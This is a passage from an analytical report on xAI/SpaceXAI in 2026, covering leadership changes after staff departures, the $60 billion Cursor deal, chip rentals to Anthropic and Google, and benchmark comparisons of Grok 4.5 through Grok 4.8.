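Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became xAI's president in April. He wrote in a memo to staff that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors. He left model training to AI specialists: Devendra Chaplot for pretraining, Aman Madaan for model infrastructure, Aditya Gupta and Beibin Li for post-training, and Xuhui Jia and Yukun Zhu for images and video.

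SpaceX managers took over much of the rest, according to 1001rss's copy of the Business Insider article. Matt Monson, Starlink's director of software, took charge of data, Daniel Dueri, a director of software engineering at SpaceX, of the computing systems, and Jake Palmer of physical infrastructure. Musk had at times managed dozens of people directly, so the memo at least gave most engineers a manager who had time for them.

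Nicolls planned to significantly improve the "embarrassingly low" training performance of xAI's computers within two months, by about mid-June. Business Insider gave no percentage for the starting point or the goal, and SpaceX has not announced a result, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lab met the target.

SpaceX's engineers were well suited to raising compute utilisation, because much of that work is systems engineering and they had relevant experience from keeping about 9,600 satellites online.

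They had less to guide them in choosing training data, a task in which small tests misled even Microsoft's specialists. Monson's job may have included choosing the data, or it may have covered only the systems that store and move it.

In June, another Starlink engineer, Jack Garabedian, took over the human-data team from Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Garabedian had been at SpaceX since 2021. The team included hundreds of experts who trained Grok in subjects from finance to science. Such experts mostly write and grade answers for post-training, so the "training team" in Bloomberg's headline was not the pretraining team.

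According to a Bloomberg report cited in *Chaos at xAI* (Elmarhar, 2026), by late July Musk was relying on Starlink executives to steady the lab, and many of its teams had the single goal of catching up with Anthropic's Claude. Each big update to Claude became the new standard for Grok, and staff named some Slack channels after Claude.

A clear target can help a lab that keeps changing direction. But a new base model takes many months to build, and a competitor may release several updates in that time. Teams that must respond to each update will tend to focus on post-training, which gives faster results, and the pretraining team may struggle to get people for work whose benefits come a year later.

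### The Cursor purchase

Some SpaceX engineers were slow to use Grok for technical work because other tools were better, and some xAI staff wrote code with Claude, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026).

SpaceX gambled on an agreement with Cursor in April. The two companies would jointly develop tools for coding and office work, and SpaceX could later either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the joint work, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy* (2026). Buying Cursor would therefore cost SpaceX $50 billion more than not buying it. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November.

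On 16 June, four days after its shares began trading, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor and paid entirely in shares, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), an announcement from Cursor's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. The deal took effect on 14 August.

Each company had something the other lacked. Cursor had a popular product, engineers who knew how programmers used it, and too little computing power. SpaceX had the chips. In a note on the day the deal closed, Cursor told customers that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" and could build stronger models that cost less to run, as The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reported. (GPUs are the chips on which labs train and run their models.)

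Cursor's staff were probably most useful for coding and products. Two of their former colleagues, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, already ran SpaceXAI's product team. Cursor's staff had been working with SpaceXAI on model training since April, and their first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out in July. Cursor announced no change of leadership when the deal closed, so its managers seem to have kept their jobs instead of taking over SpaceXAI's departments.

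Cursor also had data that a lab can't easily collect from the web. When Cursor's model suggests an edit that a programmer has asked for, the programmer may accept it, rewrite part of it or delete it, and then run the program to see if it works. Cursor's records can show the request, the failed attempts and the correction, while a finished file on the web shows only the last version. Engineers can use the accepted edits as good examples and the rejected ones as bad examples, or turn the whole episode into a reinforcement learning task.

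All this helps most with post-training. The records can also go into a base model's training data, but would do little for its knowledge of medicine or history. Autobound (2026), a company that sells business data, repeated a blog's claim that SpaceXAI had disclosed using anonymised Cursor data to train a Grok model.

A good argument against paying $60 billion for Cursor was that programmers might easily leave it. According to The Next Web, some businesses were switching to free, open-source coding tools that send each task to a cheap model, and a few claimed to have cut their costs by 97%. If programmers do leave, SpaceX could lose both the customers and the new data. Owning the chips gives SpaceX some protection, because it can charge less for each task than a competitor that rents them.

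Cursor kept its name at first. By early December SpaceX had renamed it Grok Build, after SpaceXAI's own coding agent, as DevOps.com reported.

### Whether SpaceXAI rebuilt pretraining

Chaplot is the person most likely to have rebuilt the pretraining team, because the April memo put him in charge of it. But a month later the team reportedly had only a handful of members, and SpaceX has not said how large it became or who joined.

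Training continued, however. On 20 May, six days after Wayt's article, SpaceX said in its prospectus that Grok 5 was "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", its newer data centre. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the passage on a blog.

That is compatible with a shrunken team. People who had since left could have designed and started the run, leaving a few others to watch it. The phrase might also cover trial runs.

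But the plan was ambitious for so few people. SpaceX told investors in June that it expected its next models to grow towards "multiple trillions of parameters", and training models of that size is much harder than repeating an earlier training run.

SpaceX probably rebuilt pretraining by dividing the work. Chaplot's group could choose the model design, SpaceX engineers could keep the chips in use, and Cursor's staff could contribute coding data and help with training. This is a guess from job titles and the terms of the partnership. Such a division would explain how SpaceXAI could keep training large models without announcing many pretraining hires. It would also leave the lab heavily dependent on Chaplot and a few colleagues for decisions about model design.

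### Renting chips to Anthropic and Google

In early May, SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic, the company its own teams were trying to catch. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) pointed out. Google signed a similar contract about a month later.

SpaceX disclosed the fees and dates in its filings, and Fortune (2026) gave the number of chips in each deal:

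| | Anthropic, May terms | Google |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| End of contract | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Approximate total | $45 billion | $30 billion |
| Fee per chip per hour | $5.27 | $11.46 |

The last row is the monthly fee divided by the number of chips and by the 730 hours in an average month. Google pays more than twice as much per chip, perhaps because it gets newer ones or needed them quickly. It described the deal as "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, according to The Next Web.

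At Anthropic's rate, SpaceX could earn about $133 million by renting out the 25 million chip-hours that low utilisation wasted in the earlier hypothetical run.

The totals are uncertain because the contracts can be ended early. Anthropic and SpaceX can each end their agreement with 90 days' notice. The same applies to Google's contract after 31 December 2026, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. This is probably why SpaceX reported $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed between April and June, far less than the $75 billion in the table.

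From January to March, the AI business had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.5 billion. In the next three months, revenue rose to $2.56 billion and the loss fell to $1.26 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The new cloud rental contracts brought in $1.6 billion of that revenue. The rest of the business, including Grok subscriptions, brought in about $960 million, 17% more than in the previous quarter.

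Renting out chips brought in about 62% of the AI revenue and accounted for most of its growth. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* overstated that share when it said the revenue came "almost entirely" from rentals.

The contracts grew too. By November, Anthropic was paying about $3.1 billion a month and Google about $800 million, according to *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. Google's figure is below the contract price. It may be a rough estimate, or SpaceX may have supplied fewer chips than planned, for which the contract allowed a lower fee. Anthropic's filings show it could spend up to $120.5 billion, according to *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (International Business Times UK, 2026). That would cover almost 39 months at the November rate.

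### Spare capacity or a new main business

SpaceX's defenders can argue that it was renting out chips it could not use well and spending the money on Grok. There is good technical evidence for the first claim. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that communication delays and mismatched chips made it hard for SpaceX to connect Colossus 1, its older data centre, to the others.

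Delays and mismatches are especially harmful to pretraining, because the chips in a run have to combine their results after each batch of text before starting the next, so one slow chip or connection holds up all the others. Answering users' questions is easier to divide, because each question needs only a small group of chips. A data centre that was awkward for one large Grok run could therefore still be very useful to Anthropic.

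SpaceX also seems to have had plenty of chips left. It had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in the second quarter. If each rented chip, with its cooling and other equipment, uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, the 435,000 chips promised to the two customers would need between 47% and 62% of that. The rest could power more than 250,000 chips, far more than the 8,192 Microsoft used to train its trillion-parameter model.

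So SpaceXAI probably needed people more than chips that summer. A pretraining team of five cannot design enough worthwhile experiments to use hundreds of thousands of chips, and the spring departures may have left some of the chips idle.

Musk insisted that Grok was still a serious project. "I will never give up. Never," he wrote in May, after the prospectus revealed Anthropic's payments, according to The Standard. In August he told staff that SpaceX "must succeed on the software front". The company kept releasing models and bought Cursor. It paid for Cursor in shares, so Anthropic's payments did not fund the purchase.

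Rent from the two contracts could fund data centres. At the original prices, it would come to about $6.5 billion a quarter, somewhat less than the $7.7 billion SpaceX spent on AI buildings and equipment from January to March. At the November rates, it would come to $11.7 billion.

Others thought SpaceX should make renting out its chips its main AI business. Advisor Perspectives' May column *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) argued that Musk was better at building physical systems than at competing over models. Google and Amazon had struggled with shortages of power and equipment, while xAI had built its first Memphis data centre in under four months. The column quoted the analyst Ben Thompson, who thought xAI was not suited "temperamentally and economically" to competing over models.

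The rentals probably caused few of the 50 departures Wayt counted, because news of the Anthropic deal came out only a week before the article. Some staff may have known about the negotiations, though. The deal could still have discouraged researchers from joining afterwards.

The "spare capacity" explanation was also incomplete from the start, because Anthropic's contract covered part of Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5, as well as the troublesome older site. It became less convincing as Anthropic's payments rose to two and a half times the original fee. SpaceX now plans to spend another $74 billion on data centres in Texas and Arizona, according to Kitson, and any capacity it builds there for customers would not be spare.

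SpaceXAI was cutting projects by then. Besides the Imagine layoffs, it ended an "AI tutoring programme" in September. xAI used to call its data annotators "AI tutors", so this may have been the human-data work that Garabedian had taken over in June. The company also moved staff from Digital Optimus, an AI agent project, to Grok's core functions, which suggests that Musk was concentrating on Grok.

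Musk reportedly demanded that technical staff pay more attention to revenue per GPU than to technical benchmarks, which is the strongest evidence that renting out chips had become the priority. He also briefly renamed an internal group chat to refer to selling computing power, on the grounds that the company's own products weren't competitive enough.

The demand means engineers must justify using chips that Anthropic would pay for. A product team can point to subscriptions, but a pretraining team that wants 100,000 chips for three months is asking SpaceX to give up about $1.15 billion in rent, at Anthropic's original rate, for a model that will earn nothing until it is finished and may turn out badly. The rule rewards efficiency, since a team that doubles its compute utilisation needs half as many chip-hours. But if Musk applied it strictly, SpaceXAI would find it hard to justify the trial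 runs that a new pretraining team needs in order to learn.

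## The Grok models that followed

SpaceXAI released three main Grok models between July and September 2026 and was working on two more in early December. Two of the three released had new base models, whereas a lab that had lost the ability to pretrain would have to keep reworking its last one.

| Model | Promised | Released | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Slightly earlier | 8 July | New, 1.5 trillion parameters |
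| Grok 4.6 | No known date | 12 August | Probably Grok 4.5's |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 to 10 September | 21 September | New and larger |
| Grok 4.8 | Limited access in mid-November, then one or two weeks of polishing | No general release by 6 December | Probably new, reportedly 2.5 trillion parameters |
| Grok 5 | Better than Claude Opus 5.5 by January or February 2027 | Not by 6 December | Reportedly in training in May |

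### Which releases needed pretraining

Grok 4.5 was the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). Musk said it had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor, according to *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. Engineers normally fix the number of parameters before pretraining, so the larger Grok 4.5 almost certainly had a new base model.

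Much of that base was probably the old team's work. Pretraining reportedly finished in May, the month of Wayt's article, and the design and test runs must have come earlier, so someone who left in late April could have worked on nearly all of it. Post-training and final checks then took about two months. According to an internal memo described in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies delayed the launch in the last week to make the model more efficient.

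The best evidence that the new base was an improvement comes from a test of factual knowledge, since a model learns most of its facts in pretraining. Artificial Analysis adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives nothing if the model declines to answer. Grok 4.3, the previous model, got 35% of the questions right, and Grok 4.5 got 52%. But the new model was also much more willing to guess. On questions it did not get right, Grok 4.3 gave a wrong answer 25% of the time and otherwise mostly declined. Grok 4.5 gave a wrong answer 54% of the time. For every 100 questions, those percentages mean roughly this:

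| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 | 19 |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 | 26 |

(The published scores are 18 and 26, and the difference for Grok 4.3 is due to rounding.) Cursor's records of code edits would have added little general knowledge, so the extra right answers probably came mostly from the larger base model.

Grok 4.6 came out five weeks later and probably did not have a new base model, since SpaceXAI mentioned one only for the next model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a "longer supplemental training run" than Grok 4.5 had received, using AI-written material on reasoning and technical subjects, engineering data, and a better optimiser. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that the company counted the extra training time among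 the model's main improvements. Grok 4.5 then generated new sample answers for Grok 4.6 to imitate, and other software filtered out the bad ones. The final stage of training was reinforcement learning.

The supplemental run was more than ordinary post-training. Microsoft's pretraining team did similar work before handing over its model. So people at SpaceXAI could still do part of a pretraining team's job that summer, including work on the optimiser, Juntang Zhuang's speciality. They could have been remaining staff, new hires or people from Cursor.

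SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says that the September model "uses a new, larger base model". The company did not give the base model's size or pretraining dates. If Grok 4.7 needed about two months between pretraining and release, as Grok 4.5 did, its pretraining ended in late July. Much of the run would then have taken place after the exits, although people who had left may have chosen the design and the data.

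Grok 4.7 is therefore good evidence that SpaceXAI could still finish a large pretraining run. It is weaker evidence that the lab could design a better one, because the improvements in Grok 4.7 included both the new base and a longer reinforcement learning run with harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete.

SpaceX was also looking for more training data. In August, Musk said Grok 4.7 would get additional training on a huge collection of SpaceX's own data, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). A month later, SpaceX was informally discussing whether to buy customer and operating records from failed start-ups, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Constantin's *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (2026). Meanwhile, Ireland's data regulator was still investigating whether Grok had been lawfully trained on Europeans' public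 posts on X, an inquiry it had opened in April 2025.

### How far behind Grok was

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines about nine tests, including tests of coding, office work and science. The table compares the newest Grok model with the highest-scoring model at the time.

| Date | Grok model | Score | Leading model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 9 June | Grok 4.3 | 38 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 22 |
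| 8 July | Grok 4.5 | 54 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 6 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | 61 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 2 |
| October to November, new index | Grok 4.7 | 35 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 23 |

The June row uses scores from July, because Anthropic's Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June and Grok 4.3 was still the latest Grok model. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic and OpenAI already had models that scored at least 51 on this scale, at least 13 points more than Grok 4.3.

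Grok 4.5 closed most of the gap, but other labs were catching up too. By mid-July six labs had a model that scored above 50, up from two in early June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Grok 4.5's targets in the internal memo had been Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Within two days of Grok 4.5's launch, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59. The Chinese company Moonshot AI followed on 16 July with Kimi K3, which scored 57.

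Grok 4.5's biggest advantage was its price. It cost $0.31 to run per test task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5.

In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) put Grok 4.6 level with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was strongest at agentic work, in which it uses tools over many steps, and less impressive at answering hard questions directly, which suggests that post-training contributed a lot. Grok 4.6 scored 61, five points more than Grok 4.5's 56. Grok 4.5 had earlier scored 54, but it, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each gained two points by August, probably because of small changes to the index or the testing.

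By November, Grok's scores were much lower because the tests had changed, although neither Grok 4.7 nor Grok 4.6 had lost any ability. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* page gave them scores of 35 and 31, respectively. Artificial Analysis (2026) had begun replacing the easier tests on 4 September, and the version it introduced on 27 October gave 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers.

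The new index also widened the gaps between models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader, whereas the best open model had been only three points behind on the previous version. If Grok's gap widened in the same proportion, its 23-point gap would have been about six points on the old scale. This is a rough estimate, because models have different strengths.

A model's position among its rivals is easier to compare across versions of the index. In August, Grok 4.6 was just ahead of Kimi K3. On the new index, Grok 4.7 was 11 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and one point behind Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. So SpaceXAI did lose ground during the autumn.

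Some of that was because competitors had released newer models, but Grok 4.7 was behind when it launched. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57 on the new index, was already out (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Astra had tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for the lead on an earlier version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

SpaceXAI mostly compared Grok 4.7 with Fable 5.1 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Its own figures show where the model was strong and weak:

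| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line tasks) | 20.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 53.0% | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 48.5% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

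Musk had predicted in August that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", but GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, beat it on DeepSWE and HealthBench. Grok 4.7 beat both rivals in electrical engineering, although Deutscher pointed out that GPT-6 Astra did better.

The command-line results also suggest that Grok's August score overstated its ability. Grok 4.6 had matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, but on these harder tasks it succeeded barely half as often. Part of the autumn gap had probably existed all along, but the older tests were too easy to reveal it. However, Grok 4.6 also matched Fable 5 on a private test of long office projects, so the August result wasn't just a product of training on public test questions.

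Grok 4.7 was still an improvement on Grok 4.6. At its lowest effort setting, it matched Grok 4.6's score at the highest setting and cost $2.92 per task instead of $4.68. The improvement could be due to the new base model, the longer reinforcement learning run or both. But at its highest setting, Grok 4.7 cost $7.77 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 20 points more for $1.27, so Grok had lost the price advantage it had in July.

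### Grok 4.8 and Grok 5

Musk said in September that Grok 4.8 had 2.5 trillion parameters, according to Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026), which cites the technology site TestingCatalog. On 10 November he said the model had finished pretraining and started reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He called it a major departure from Grok 4.7. That description and the stated size suggest a third new base model since the spring.

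Musk was unusually modest about its quality. When asked how it compared with Claude Opus 5.5, he replied "Not as good" and called Anthropic's model a masterpiece. He also said that Grok 4.8 did not impress him in its current state, though its scores were still rising. Because he has an incentive to praise an upcoming product, these remarks are more believable than his earlier promises. However, they describe an unfinished model, and no independent scores are available.

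Musk blamed some of the delay on a rewrite of the lab's software. SpaceXAI had replaced JAX, Google's library for training models, and SGLang, a free program for running them, with its own C and C++ code. It had also heavily revised the sample answers used in fine-tuning. By this account, the rewrite affected reinforcement learning and how finished models were run, so the delay may have had little to do with pretraining.

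Some users of Grok Bot, the company's agent, were due to get access to Grok 4.8 in mid-November, followed by one or two weeks of polishing. On 29 November the model was reportedly still in testing, with no published price, benchmark result or release date, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026). By 6 December the promised window had passed. A rumour that the model would appear on 9 December came from one X user's reading of a pale "9" in a teaser image.

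SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 came 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came 40 days after that. By 6 December, 76 days had passed since Grok 4.7. A much larger model, new software or a shortage of experienced people could each explain a longer wait.

In November, Musk said he expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). That means between about 10 January and 10 February 2027. He had missed his earlier deadlines for coding and wrongly predicted both the date and the quality of Grok 4.7. Even if he is right this time, Opus 5.5 was already on sale in October, and Anthropic may have a better model by the time Grok 5 passes it.

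SpaceX told investors in May that Grok 5 was already in training. The company has not said whether it restarted that run, changed its plans, or released the result under another number.

### How much the departures explain

SpaceXAI was behind before most of the 50 people left, as Musk and Michael Nicolls had both acknowledged by April. When Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.3 on 30 April, it scored 321 rating points above the previous Grok in a comparison of office work, which means it should win about 86% of head-to-head comparisons with the older model. A month later, it was still at least 13 points behind the leaders on the overall index. The people who left had helped to build the earlier Grok models, so they, or the conditions they worked under, may have caused some of the lab's weakness.

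Grok's gap with the leader on the index shrank from 22 points to two in the nine weeks after 9 June, despite the loss of more than 50 people. The departing staff had probably already done much of the work on Grok 4.5, and the lab benefited from it after they left. The change in the gap is therefore a poor measure of the effect of the exits.

Cursor's involvement also makes the summer results hard to interpret. Its staff began working with SpaceXAI in April, while people were still leaving the lab, and some of the improvement was in coding, the work Cursor knew best. On Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents, Grok 4.5 scored 76, about the same as GPT-5.5, and used less than a third as many tokens. Records of programmers' edits could have taught it to make changes with fewer wasted steps, but there is little evidence that SpaceXAI trained on such records. Cursor's engineers might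 have helped just as much through their work on training. Either way, the models show what SpaceXAI could do with Cursor's help, and the lab might have done much worse alone.

Grok's fall in position during the autumn fits the theory of a delayed loss better. A base model takes many months to design and train, so the loss of pretraining staff between February and May should begin to affect models like Grok 4.7 and have a stronger effect on Grok 4.8. Grok 4.7 was the first of the new models to undergo much of its pretraining after the staff left, and it was well behind GPT-6 Astra at launch.

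But over the same months, competitors improved quickly, the lab's teams were trying to catch up with each new version of Claude, and SpaceX was renting more of its computing power to Anthropic. Any of these could have widened the gap even if every researcher had stayed.

The software rewrite could be a separate cause of delay or a consequence of the exits. When the engineers who know an old system leave, their successors may find it easier to build a new one than to learn the old one. SpaceX had also put its own managers in charge of much of the engineering, and C++ is a common language for rocket and satellite software. If the exits led to the rewrite, they delayed Grok 4.8 through the loss of people who knew the training software, a group that would include more than the pretraining team. But Musk has not linked the rewrite to anyone's departure, and he might equally have ordered it for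 speed if the old staff had stayed.

There are similar doubts about two reported failures inside the lab. SpaceXAI reportedly deleted two to three weeks of coding data by accident. If the data was for post-training, the coding team could have lost a large part of the five or six weeks between summer releases. The deletion would have mattered much less to a base model trained on trillions of tokens. Staff also allegedly cut corners to meet deadlines, which fits the complaint from The Information's sources that training deadlines were unrealistic. Inexperienced or overstretched teams are more likely to make both kinds of mistake, but well-staffed teams make them too. If the deadlines came first, they could have caused both the poor work and the resignations.

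No other lab is a good comparison for SpaceXAI. The ideal one would have the same chips, deadlines and help from Cursor, but would have kept its pretraining team. OpenAI and Anthropic had much larger staffs and better models to begin with. Thinking Machines also lost many of its founders, but its November release, Inkling 2 Mini, is a small model with downloadable weights that scored 20 on the index and was never meant to compete with the largest Grok models.

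Grok 4.8 should provide better evidence than the earlier releases, because most of its pretraining probably took place after the exits. The knowledge test that Grok 4.5 did well on would be more useful than Grok 4.8's overall score, which will also reflect everything done to the base model after pretraining. With a trillion more parameters than Grok 4.5, Grok 4.8 should answer noticeably more of the test's questions correctly. If it barely improves, the fault probably lies in its pretraining, and a shortage of experienced pretraining staff would be one of the likelier reasons. A large gain would suggest that the people who stayed and those SpaceX brought in had learned to do the job.
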